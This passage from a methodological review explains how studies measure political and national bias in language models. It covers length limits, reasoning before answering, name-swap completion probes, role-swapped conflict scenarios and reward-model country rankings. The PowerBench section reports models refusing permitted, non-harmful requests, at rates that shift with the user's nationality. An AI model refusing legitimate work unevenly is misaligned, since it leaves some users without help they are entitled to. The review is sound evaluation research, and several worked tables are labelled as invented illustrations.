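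Two answers of equal length can differ in how much they hedge. All the models devoted about two-thirds of their words to arguments, but Qwen3.7-Plus used another 23.0% to state a position or make a recommendation, compared with 10.2% for Grok. An answer can also mention both sides without being balanced. One of Grok's answers about capital punishment gives arguments from both sides but dismisses those for abolition, which a count of the arguments would not show.

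Length did not reverse the models' political leaning. The arguments that the models kept under the four shortest length limits leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones for all eight models. So did the arguments that got the most space in longer answers, although Grok's economic leaning was small. These two results come from different measures, and each pools several limits, so they don't show whether the leaning grows or shrinks with length. The study also didn't measure favourability towards countries, where short answers may leave out different arguments.

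### Whether short tests predict long texts

Many bias tests use one-token answers because they take little compute, on the assumption that a model biased in one word will also be biased in a story. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked this for gender and occupations. Its short test gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the long tests, models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users ("personas") and exercises for people learning English. All the tests covered the same 40 occupations.

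The table compares how seven models rank in short and long tests on three measures of bias: how far the model was from treating men and women equally, how much it favoured men overall, and how well it matched stereotypes. Each figure is the correlation between the short-test ranking and a long-test ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Long text | Maximum tokens | Distance from equality | Favours men overall | Matches stereotypes |
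| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedtime stories | 1,000 | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | 150 | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 100 | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the short and long tests is 0.12. In all nine cases, the model that scored as least biased of the seven on the short test was not the least biased on the long test. With only seven models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out a moderate relationship.

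Length is probably not the main reason for the mismatch. The language exercises were the shortest of the three texts, but they didn't consistently match the short test better than the stories did. Results from the long tests also barely correlated with each other (0.04 to 0.18 on average). The task seems to matter at least as much as the number of words. A researcher who wants to know how a model describes Nigeria in news articles should therefore test news articles rather than some other kind of long text.

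### Reasoning before a choice

When a model explains itself before choosing, its overall probability of choosing A is an average over all the explanations it might write:

P(A) = P(r1) × P(A after r1) + P(r2) × P(A after r2) + …

Here r1 and r2 are different explanations. Suppose the model starts with a fishing treaty in 55% of cases and then blames Chile with a probability of 90%. In the other 45%, it starts with the damage to the boats and blames Chile with a probability of 10%. Its overall probability of blaming Chile is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1, or 54%, which is close to neutral. If greedy decoding produces the treaty explanation every time, the researcher measures 90%, which gives log-odds of 2.2 instead of 0.16. A study that measures a choice after reasoning therefore needs many sampled explanations.

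Libovický tested the effect of reasoning on answers to the World Values Survey. One version of each prompt asked for a number "and nothing else", and the other asked for a step-by-step justification first. These are the mean squared differences between the models' answers in English and those of Americans, where lower means closer:

| Model | Greedy, number only | Greedy, with reasoning | Sampling, number only | Sampling, with reasoning |
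| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.188 | 0.041 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.199 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

With reasoning and sampling, Mistral's distance from Americans is 0.022, the same as the distance between Britons and Czechs. With reasoning and greedy decoding, Mistral's distance is more than eight times as large. Libovický recommends combining reasoning with sampling, which brought three of the four models closer to Americans but doubled EuroLLM's distance from them.

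Reasoning can also change which countries a model resembles. When Qwen gave only a number, its sampled answers were about equally far from those of Americans (0.074) and Iranians (0.076). After reasoning, the distances were 0.062 and 0.105, so a researcher would report that Qwen is much closer to Americans than to Iranians. Mistral moved closer to all six countries in the study, including Iran and China, and EuroLLM moved away from all six. A researcher who compared these two models only with the United States would mistake a general shift for a change in their attitude to American values.

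With reasoning, Mistral's average answers moved closer to those of Americans, but the correlations between its answers to different questions moved further from theirs, with the difference growing from 1.17 to 1.62.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of length. Each model answered all the questions in one conversation, so with reasoning, every new answer followed a long series of earlier justifications. Some of the effect could come from this extra text rather than from reasoning about the current question.

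### Reasoning and neutrality

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning before answering affects the opinions models express. They gave ten models questions on 20 topics, such as abortion, immigration and global conflicts. Each model answered every question directly, after reasoning, and after rereading its reasoning and reconsidering, five times each. A strong stance scored 1, a mild one 0.5, and a neutral answer or refusal 0.

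Reasoning made six of the ten models less neutral. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.45 to 0.64, Qwen 2.5 72B's from 0.36 to 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.43 to 0.57, while the other three rose by 0.02 or less. Llama 3.3 70B, which took the strongest stances when it answered directly, fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The models therefore became more alike, but the average across all ten hardly changed, rising from 0.53 to 0.56.

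The GPT models' scores may have risen largely because the models refused less often. Their refusals fell substantially with reasoning. On abortion, GPT-4 Turbo gave a usable stance only 9% of the time when it answered directly, and all those answers were strongly pro-choice. Fewer refusals alone could produce a rise as large as GPT-4o's, from 0.45 to 0.64. A model that answers 60% of the questions with an average strength of 0.75 and refuses the rest would score 0.45, and if it answered 85% with the same average strength, it would score 0.64.

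Kour and colleagues also measured whether a model took similar positions on different questions about the same topic. Reasoning had mixed effects on this consistency, while reconsidering raised it slightly for all ten models. But reconsidering also made eight of the models more neutral, and a model that always answers "neutral" is perfectly consistent by this measure, so the gain may be weak evidence that their opinions became more coherent. Reasoning also made nine of the ten models vary their answers slightly more when the same question was repeated.

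Some answers changed because a model stopped answering as a person would and began answering as an AI. Llama 3.3 70B first wrote that it was extremely concerned about AI systems using its personal data. After reflection, it wrote that it has no personal data and changed its answer to "not at all concerned". This moves its score from one end of the scale to the other, but it isn't evidence that the model became less concerned about privacy.

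The instructions may also have contributed. The reasoning prompt included a sample answer that argues for slightly higher taxes on the rich, and the reconsidering prompt included a sample that moves from a slight increase to a significant one. Such examples could encourage a model to take a side. Merzlyakova and colleagues ran a simpler comparison, telling models either to explain their free-text answers or not to explain them. This instruction had only a modest effect on measured gender bias.

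### Separating length from reasoning

A better test would ask the same questions and request answers of three lengths, for example one sentence, 100 words and 300 words. With 40 disputes, the countries named in both orders, and 20 samples per prompt, this takes 4,800 answers. The same classifier should label every answer as favouring the first country, favouring the second, or favouring neither, with refusals as a separate category. People should check its labels at each length, because a classifier that works on single sentences may fail on essays.

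Here is an invented result:

| | One sentence | 100 words | 300 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours Chile | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| Favours Peru | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Neither | 40% | 58% | 70% |

The model takes sides less often in longer answers, which narrows the gap between the countries from 20 points to 10. The answers that do take a side favor Chile two to one at every length, so the narrower gap doesn't show that the model became less biased in which country it favors.

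To test whether reasoning changes a choice, a researcher needs three versions of the same prompt. The model chooses immediately in the first, after neutral filler text in the second, and after its own explanation in the third. The filler is as long as the model's typical explanation and doesn't judge either country. Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of having more text before the choice, and comparing the last two shows the effect of what the explanation says.

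In Bladon and Bent's test, a fixed neutral filler text alone produced more than a third of the drop in Gemma's score on China. Without this control, researchers would attribute the whole drop to Gemma's reasoning.

Answer length can also bias the scorer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length biases in every reward model it tested, with some giving higher scores to long answers and others to short ones. A researcher who scores the three lengths with a reward model could therefore mistake the model's length bias for a difference in how the answers treat a country.

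### Answers that end too early

Researchers can limit answer length with a word limit in the prompt or a token limit in the software. The model can take a word limit into account when ending its answer, whereas a token limit cuts the text off, even in the middle of a sentence. Compliance with word limits varies, so researchers should measure the actual length. In *RECOM* (2026), a test of answers to questions from Reddit, the same instruction to stay under 50 words produced averages from 11.9 to 32.8 words, depending on the model.

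Suppose a model gives this answer about the fishing dispute:

"Chile had good reasons to seize the boats. They were fishing inside its waters, and their crews had ignored two warnings. But Peru has a fair claim to the same waters, and Chile had rejected its offer of talks. The two countries share the blame."

The correct label for the full answer is "neither". If a token limit stops the answer after "warnings", only a defence of Chile remains, and a stance classifier will label it as favouring Chile.

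Suppose the researcher collects 200 answers. Without a limit, 40 favour Chile, 40 favour Peru and 120 favour neither. The limit cuts off 60 of those 120 before they reach the other country's case. Of these 60, 45 start with Chile's case and 15 with Peru's.

| | Complete answers | With the token limit | Cut-off answers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours Chile | 40 | 85 | 40 |
| Favours Peru | 40 | 55 | 40 |
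| Neither | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The length limit creates a 15-point gap in favour of Chile that doesn't exist in the complete answers. Swapping the order of the countries in the prompt won't remove the gap if the model starts with Chile's case either way. Discarding the cut-off answers removes the gap in this example, but the share of neutral answers is then 43% instead of 60%, because balanced answers tend to be longer.

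Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan found that on social questions, an average of 62.5% of models' answers opened with a libertarian argument. But models also dismissed the opening argument more often when it was authoritarian (9.6% of the time) than when it was libertarian (2.0%). An answer that ends before the dismissal would seem to endorse the authoritarian argument, so cutting answers short can hide a leaning as well as exaggerate it.

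Cutting off an answer can change its stance label, because the stance often depends on the conclusion, which tends to come last. The personas in Lum and colleagues' study sometimes stopped mid-sentence at 150 tokens, but this didn't affect their gender labels, because each persona was about one person whose gender stayed the same throughout.

The safest approach is to request a length in the prompt and set the token limit far above it. Software usually records whether a model stopped by itself or reached the limit, so researchers can count the cut-off answers separately and run those prompts again with a higher limit. For models that reason before they answer, the limit may include the reasoning. A model that uses 900 of its 1,000 tokens on reasoning has only 100 left for the answer, which is why *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* used low reasoning settings. Researchers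 should also count cut-off answers separately for each language. Many models need more tokens for a sentence in Hindi than for the same sentence in English, so a limit that doesn't affect English answers could cut off Hindi ones and make the model look more one-sided in Hindi.

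## Completions in which only the country or group changes

In a completion probe, a researcher repeats a sentence or request with only the country or group name changed, and compares the texts the model writes or the probabilities it assigns. For example, a base model will complete the sentence "People from Denmark are", and will usually complete it differently if "Denmark" is replaced with "Libya". Every other word is the same, so a consistent difference must come from the name. The model never has to state an opinion, so the method also works on models that decline to state one.

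### What else changes with the name

The swap shows that the name caused the difference, but not which of the name's properties did. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with gender. Changing "boy" to "girl" changes only the gender, while "woman" also changes the age, "lady" also changes the formality, and "sister" adds a family relationship. A researcher who compared "boy" with "lady" couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

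Replacing one country name with another can also change other features of the sentence. "Kyrgyzstan" is rarer than "France", and a model may split it into several tokens. "Netherlands" needs "the" in front of it and "Chile" doesn't. In Spanish and German, other words in the sentence have to change to agree with the new name. Naming a nationality can also be unusual, because German writers rarely mention that a person in Germany is German. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore compare "the Turk" with a plain "him" in German. This keeps both sentences natural, but only one of them mentions a nationality.

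Real differences between countries are the hardest thing to account for. If a model continues "I saw news about Syria today, and" with a report of fighting, but doesn't do so for Iceland, it may simply be reflecting what the news about each country has been like. The difference is evidence of unfair treatment only if the facts shouldn't affect the text. Those facts matter less in a sentence such as "A musician from Syria is coming next week, and", so the choice of template partly determines what the test measures.

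### Rating sampled continuations

Both of those sentences come from an early test of this kind by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They put ten country names into ten templates and had each model write 1,000 continuations of every prompt, or 100,000 texts per model. A sentiment classifier, a program that rates how positive a text is, then scored each text from 0 to 1.

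Comparing average scores could miss a difference. Suppose half the texts about country X score 0.1 and half score 0.9, while all the texts about country Y score 0.5. The averages are equal, although the model writes about X in extremes. Huang and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which also appears in some survey comparisons. For sentiment scores, it can be calculated like this:

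distance = average over all thresholds t from 0 to 1 of |share of X's texts above t − share of Y's texts above t|

For thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, half of X's texts and all of Y's are above the threshold, so the gap is 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, half of X's texts and none of Y's are above it, so the gap is still 0.5. The gap is 0 at all other thresholds, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Huang and colleagues average this distance over all 45 pairs of countries and all ten templates. A second measure compares the texts about each country with the texts about all ten countries.

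The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show which country the model treats better. Chance alone also puts it above zero, even when both samples come from the same distribution. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance between two such samples is about 0.06 with 50 texts each and about 0.014 with 1,000 each. In one check, people rather than a classifier rated 50 continuations of "Libya is" and 50 of "Iceland is". The distance was 0.291, far too large to be due to chance.

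Huang and colleagues first ran a long list of names through their model and kept the ten for which it produced the most positive or most negative text: Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, Iraq, Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. Their averages therefore describe the gap between the extremes, and a random pair of countries would probably differ less.

Retraining the models to write equally positive text about every country cut the distance between Libya and Iceland to 0.155. But a model can get a perfect score by ignoring the country's name. In the model trained on Wikipedia, the strongest retraining lowered the share of continuations that mentioned the country from 31.1% to 2.1%. Anyone who uses a completion probe to compare models should therefore also check that the texts are still about the country.

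The classifier can be biased too. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers by swapping the group names in sentences. A simple German classifier often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when the sentence mentioned a minority. Classifiers built on pretrained language models were also biased, but their ratings changed by smaller amounts.

Huang and colleagues guarded against such bias by using three classifiers. One of them only counts positive and negative words, so it can't have learned anything about Libya. It was 69.6% accurate on a standard test, compared with 92.7% for their best-documented alternative. Researchers can also replace the name with a placeholder before scoring, although the rest of the text may still reveal the country.

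### Sentiment and regard

Even an unbiased sentiment classifier can measure the wrong thing. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes sentiment from "regard", which is how well a text makes the reader think of the group. In the paper's examples, XYZ stands for a member of the group. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but negative regard.

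People labeled 302 sentences for both sentiment and regard, with the group's name replaced by XYZ. The two labels correlated at 0.95 for sentences about how others saw a person. For sentences about jobs, the correlation was 0.70, because a sentence can describe a disreputable job without using negative words. In continuations by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the gaps between groups in negative ratings were larger for regard than for sentiment. GPT-2 wrote more negative text about Black people than about white people, and more about gay people than about straight people. It was more negative about men in sentences about how others saw a person, and more negative about women in sentences about jobs.

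Regard is closer to favourability than sentiment is, and it is less affected by true but negative facts. "Syrians have shown great courage through years of war" contains bad news but is favourable to Syrians. A sentiment classifier might give it a lower score because of the word "war", which would make a model look hostile to any country that has been through a war.

Some studies look for one particular stereotype instead of a general rating. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3 complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and counted the completions that contained words related to violence. 66% did, compared with 13% to 15% for Christians.

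Their word list includes "shot", so it would count a joke about two shots of vodka as violent, and GPT-3 wrote such a joke in a related test. But they used the same list for every religion, so errors like this are unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points. The result depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. Adding a sentence praising Muslims at the start lowered the average rate of violent completions to 46% across 50 adjectives, and to 20% for the six that worked best. "Calm" made no significant difference, while "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked well because they steered the text towards other topics. A figure like 66% therefore applies to one name in one template, and researchers need to test several templates before they can conclude much about the name.

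### Comparing the probability of fixed sentences

A completion probe can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed sentences. This needs no classifier because the researcher already knows what the sentences mean. However, a rare name makes any sentence less probable.

In an invented example, a model expresses a slightly better opinion of Kyrgyzstan than of France. It gives "friendly" a probability of 0.02 after "Kyrgyzstan is a" and 0.01 after "France is a".

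| | France | Kyrgyzstan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the name | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of "is a" | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "friendly" | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Probability of "country" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perplexity of the sentence | 13.8 | 30.2 |
| Log-probability of "… is a friendly country" | −13.1 | −17.0 |
| Log-probability of "… is a country" | −10.8 | −15.4 |
| Difference | −2.3 | −1.6 |

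Perplexity suggests that the model is much readier to call France friendly (13.8 against 30.2, where lower means more expected). The whole advantage comes from the name, which is 100 times as likely for France. To correct for this, subtract the log-probability of a neutral sentence with the same name:

corrected score = log P(test sentence) − log P(neutral sentence)

Both sentences begin with the name, so the name's probability appears in both terms and cancels. Kyrgyzstan now scores 0.7 higher (the logarithm of 2), which is correct because "friendly" was twice as likely after its name.

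Perplexity also depends on the number of tokens in each name. The table treats each name as a single token. Suppose the model splits "Kyrgyzstan" into three, and the second and third are almost certain given the first. The probability of the sentence barely changes, but perplexity is now averaged over seven tokens instead of five, so it falls from 30.2 to 11.4. Kyrgyzstan would then look better than France. Subtracting total log-probabilities is therefore safer than subtracting perplexities.

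The correction depends on the choice of neutral sentence. Encyclopedias often explain that Kyrgyzstan is a country, but few readers need to be told this about France. If the model gives "country" a probability of 0.3 after "Kyrgyzstan is a", rather than the 0.05 assumed in the table, the corrected score for Kyrgyzstan drops to −3.4 and France is ahead again. Averaging over several neutral sentences makes such errors less likely. Where possible, it is better to compare "friendly" with its opposite. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Kyrgyzstan is a friendly country" and "Kyrgyzstan is a hostile country" doesn't depend on how common the name is or how often people explain what it refers to.

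Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by perplexity at different stages of training, and a reward model can score the same kinds of sentences. Neither method removes the influence of true facts. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "hostile" after the name of a country that has recently invaded its neighbour.

### Why chat models need a different test

An unfinished sentence is an unusual input for a chat model, though a normal one for a base model. Given "People from Libya are", a chat model may produce a completion, a warning against generalising about a nationality, or a question about what the user wants. A sentiment classifier would rate the warning as if it described Libyans. A model that gives this warning for Libya but not for Denmark does treat the two countries differently, but the difference shows caution rather than a low opinion of Libyans.

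The probability that a chat model assigns to a fixed sentence, such as "Libya is a hostile country", is also a poor guide to how the model would answer a question about Libya.

In replications of the GPT-3 test on post-trained models, the results depended heavily on the form of the prompt. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found few violent completions and only a weak anti-Muslim bias in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and avoid toxic text. When they replaced the names of religions with common personal names associated with them, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims became clear. A test that used only the word "Muslims" would have suggested that post-training had nearly removed the bias from InstructGPT. ChatGPT's bias was many times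 stronger than InstructGPT's with either kind of prompt.

For chat models, researchers now usually swap the names inside complete requests that a user might plausibly send.

### Swapped roles in international conflicts

Poli-Bias, the conflict test by Abboud and colleagues, uses requests of this kind. In one version of a scenario set in 2028, Russia's armed forces drop a large bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other version, Ukraine drops the bomb and the victims are Russian. The town is called Eastville in both versions. Depending on the task, the model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case.

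Swapping the roles of two names in a prompt is a stronger design than replacing one name with another. The two prompts contain the same names and differ only in which name has which role, so neither prompt has a rarer or longer name than the other.

Abboud and colleagues tested seven downloadable models on 5,600 pairs of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two responses in each pair and scored them from 0 to 3 for inconsistency in loaded language, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, use of legal standards, and assignment of blame, for a total of 0 to 15. Claude judged every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. The two totals matched for only 44% of the pairs, so the final score is their average.

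Three-quarters of the prompt pairs involve countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The rest are controls with invented countries or countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. These are the average scores for five of the models:

| Model | Conflict or tension | Controls | Gap | Conflict or tension, without rejected premises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
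| Gemma 4 31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.27 |

The gap was statistically significant for all seven models. The raw scores alone would be misleading. GPT-OSS-20B has a higher score than Qwen3.5-397B but less than half the gap, because it is inconsistent about all countries, including invented ones.

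Another control measures how much two responses differ when the countries stay the same. The researchers added the word "Please" to the start of a prompt and compared the new response with the original. The average inconsistency was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries on the same items, so about two-thirds of the score would have appeared without a swap. The swap added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

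The last column of the table concerns true facts. Sometimes a model objects that the events in the scenario never happened or that one of the parties is not a state. Qwen3.5-122B objected to only one of the two versions in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs. Excluding every pair that contains such an objection lowers its score from 4.96 to 3.27. Telling the model to accept the stated facts also lowered its score, by 1.08 points. Much of the unevenness thus seems to arise because the model treats one version as less believable than the other. This still affects users, since someone who asks about one country gets an analysis and someone who asks about the other gets a correction, but it isn't the same as preferring a country.

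A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest score of the seven models, refused 21.1% of the conflict and tension prompts. It usually refused both versions of a prompt, which counts as equal treatment.

### Hiding the names from the judge

Claude, the judge, may have its own views about Russia and Ukraine, so Abboud and colleagues also gave it responses in which "Country X" and "Country Y" replaced the real names. They removed capitals, leaders and other identifying details, after which Claude could identify both countries in only about 10% of the conflict and tension pairs. Inconsistency scores for these pairs fell by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for invented countries, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The judge's knowledge of the countries therefore explains very little of the unequal treatment.

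The judge's view of which country benefits is less reliable. In the scenarios with China and the United States, Claude judged that the models had treated the United States better in 79% of the pairs with a clear direction, but this fell to 54% when the names were hidden. For Ukraine against Russia, the figure fell only from 82% to 72%. Each figure is based on about 30 pairs. Hiding the names may have removed either Claude's bias or context it needed to judge the responses properly. Either way, the test gives good evidence that models treat countries in conflict unequally, but much weaker evidence that they favour the United States over China.

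The invented countries weren't entirely neutral either. Between Aurelia and Ferrum, the models favoured Aurelia in 76% of the pairs with a clear direction. The names resemble the Latin words for "golden" and "iron", which may have made Aurelia sound nicer. The test uses several pairs of invented countries, which makes the control less dependent on any one name.

### Requests that would shift power

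In *PowerBench* (2026), Martorell, Brau and colleagues measure refusals instead of wording. They tested 24 models, 12 from American and 12 from Chinese developers, on requests from users who want to change who holds power. In one request, a recent doctoral graduate wants a new post that would take control of an archive's licensing away from its contributors. In the first of three types of request, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In the second, someone else loses power and the user gains nothing, and in the third, the user takes power from someone else. None of the requests mentions illegal or harmful methods.

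The user's country appears in the system prompt, and the other party's nationality appears in the request. The researchers then swap the two. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, labels a response as a refusal if it gives no significant help towards the user's goal. On 60 responses that people had also labelled, the model's label matched the majority label 88% of the time.

The main result is an odds ratio, calculated by dividing the odds of refusal when the United States is the other party by the odds when the user is American. It was 0.84 for requests to take power and 0.79 for requests that only reduce someone's power, so the models were more willing to help others weaken Americans than the reverse. For requests in which nobody loses power it was 1.15, so the models were more willing to help American users. The models showed no overall bias for or against China.

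These effects are small. If a model refuses a request 24% of the time with an American user, an odds ratio of 0.84 means it refuses 21% of the time when the roles are reversed. A related comparison pooled two pairings, the United States against China and American allies against Chinese allies. Raw refusal rates there differed by at most 1.7 percentage points.

Models might also treat Americans differently in any sensitive request, whether or not it involves power. To check this, Martorell and colleagues wrote 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might refuse, such as a request for a dark story or a one-sided argument. Without nationalities, the models refused 20.3% of these, close to the 23.6% refusal rate for requests to take power, so refusals were common enough for a bias to show. The researchers found no detectable nationality bias when they swapped the countries.

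A significant effect in one test and no significant effect in another don't prove that the two effects differ, so the researchers also compared them directly. Both effects against American users differed significantly from the control. But when the researchers weighted the models by usage, the comparable effects on the US–China axis no longer differed significantly from the control. GPT-5.6 Luna alone had 40% of the weight in that analysis.

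The control result doesn't mean that nationality had no effect on the control requests, because a role swap can only detect effects that depend on who does what to whom. Suppose that mentioning China anywhere raises the refusal rate by five percentage points. The rate then rises by the same amount whether the user or the other party is Chinese, so swapping the two shows no difference. Martorell and colleagues found something similar when they estimated the two roles separately. Models refused more requests involving China or its allies in either role, including the control requests. To detect an effect of merely mentioning a country, researchers need to replace it with a different one.

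The choice of countries is another possible confound. The countries aligned with China in this test include North Korea, Syria and Afghanistan, while those aligned with the United States include Japan, Sweden and Canada. The two groups differ in wealth, democracy and sanctions, any of which could affect whether a model refuses. These differences probably don't explain the results for the United States itself. Compared with the control, the models were less protective of American power whether the other side was an ally, a neutral country, a rival or China, although most of these individual differences were not statistically significant.

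American and Chinese models showed the same pattern, which seems to conflict with Bladon and Bent's finding that post-training usually moved models towards their maker's side. However, Bladon and Bent required small models to say which country had behaved better, whereas PowerBench tests whether models, most of them larger, will help a user. A model could side with its maker's country in a dispute and still be wary of helping that country's citizens take power from others.

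## Scoring completions with a reward model

With a reward model, the researcher writes an answer, changes only the country in it, and scores each version. Unlike a completion probe on a chat model, this doesn't require sampling many answers and having a judge compare them, and the model can't refuse to reply. But the researcher still has to decide which text to score and how to combine the scores, and both decisions affect which countries rank highest.

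### The Starling country probe

Ryan and colleagues ran such a test on Starling 7B, the reward model that gave "I am from {country}" higher scores for English-speaking Western countries. They searched r/AskReddit, a forum where people ask strangers questions, for phrases such as "Which Country" and "Worst Country", and found 957 questions. They removed duplicates, questions with strictly factual answers, and questions that a country's name couldn't answer, which left 554.

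Two of the researchers independently labelled each question as positive if being the answer reflects well on a country, and negative if it reflects badly. For example, "Which country has the best flag?" is positive, and "Which country do you never want to visit?" is negative. The two researchers disagreed on 10 questions (a kappa of 0.963) and settled those by discussion. ChatGPT then wrote an answer template for each question, such as "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion", and the researchers checked the templates by hand.

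They filled in the names of 181 countries and territories with more than 250,000 people, which produced about 100,000 answers for Starling to score. Within each question, they replaced the scores with ranks from 1 (highest score) to 181. On negative questions they inverted the ranks, so that the country with the highest score got 181 instead of 1. A low rank is therefore always good, and a country's result is its mean rank over all the questions. Here is an invented example with three countries and two questions:

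| | France | Kenya | Peru |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for "… has the best flag" | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score for "… has the worst cuisine" | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Rank | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Inverted rank | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Ranks give every question the same weight, even if scores vary much more on some questions than on others. But they hide the size of the differences. If all 181 scores on a question lay within 0.1 of each other, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict that a judge prefers the top answer to the bottom one at most 52.5% of the time, yet the ranks would still run from 1 to 181. A study that reports ranks should also report the typical gap between scores.

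The United States came second, behind Morocco and ahead of 99.4% of the other countries. Western Sahara came last, just below North Korea. Ryan and colleagues then compared the ranking with two polls by Gallup, an American polling company, in which about 1,000 American adults rated other countries from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable". These are the five highest and five lowest countries in the comparison:

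| Country | Mean rank of 181 | Place for Starling | Place for Americans, 2017 | Place for Americans, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 67.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Canada | 76.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 77.2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| France | 78.1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 84.4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Palestine | 111.9 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Russia | 113.9 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Iraq | 120.0 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Afghanistan | 129.1 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
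| North Korea | 152.1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Starling's order correlated at 0.926 with the 2017 poll and 0.849 with the 2023 poll. The paper gives the number of countries compared as 19 in one place and 21 in another. The published p-values fit 21, and correlations this high would be significant with either number.

Starling therefore ranks these countries much as Americans do. People in Britain or Japan might well rank them similarly, so this doesn't show that the preferences are specifically American. To find out, a researcher would need the same poll from several countries. The polls also leave out about 160 of the 181 countries, and Starling's full ranking looks less like American opinion. Morocco, Botswana, Senegal and Tunisia are all in the top ten, while Germany is below Kenya and Kazakhstan. Many of the lowest-ranked countries are in central Africa or the Middle East, but Starling doesn't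 give low scores to Africa as a whole.

Small differences in mean rank are also uninformative. If a country's rank were random on every question, its mean over 554 questions would typically be within about 2 places of the midpoint, 91. The United Kingdom and North Korea are much too far from 91 for chance to explain their positions, but Canada, Japan and France are within 2 places of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

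The choice of questions limits what the ranking can show. About 62% of the questions concern general preferences, tourism or quality of life, and only 22 concern geopolitics, so a good mean rank doesn't indicate which country Starling would favor in a dispute. Some questions measure something other than dislike. "I know absolutely nothing about {country}" counts against a country, and so does "{country} will probably start WW3", even though someone could believe that of a country they admire.

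### Full sentences or survey options

Ryan and colleagues used full sentences because they considered multiple-choice answers too short for reward models. Developers train reward models on complete chatbot answers, so a lone "B" or "Agree" is an unusual input.

Elle used survey options anyway. The reward model gets a question from OpinionQA and a numbered list of the options, followed by the text of one option as the answer, for instance "A very good thing". Elle repeats this for every option and converts the scores into shares with the softmax, the Bradley-Terry formula extended to any number of answers:

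share of option i = exp(ri) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2) + … + exp(rn))

Scores of 2, 0 and −2 become 87%, 12% and 2%, and Elle can compare these percentages with the answers of different groups of Americans. The study covered seven reward models, including Starling.

How closely a reward model matched people depended mainly on which model it was. On PRISM, a second dataset, which has feedback from people in many countries, similarity to all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. The models differed less in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, and the models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best. Agreement between the models was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), low for ethnic groups (0.3), and close to zero for citizens versus non-citizens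 (0.05).

The two designs make different assumptions. The Starling probe assumes that a high score for naming a country the best at something is favourable, and that a high score for naming it the worst is equally unfavourable. It uses only the order of the scores within each question, so it assumes nothing about their scale.

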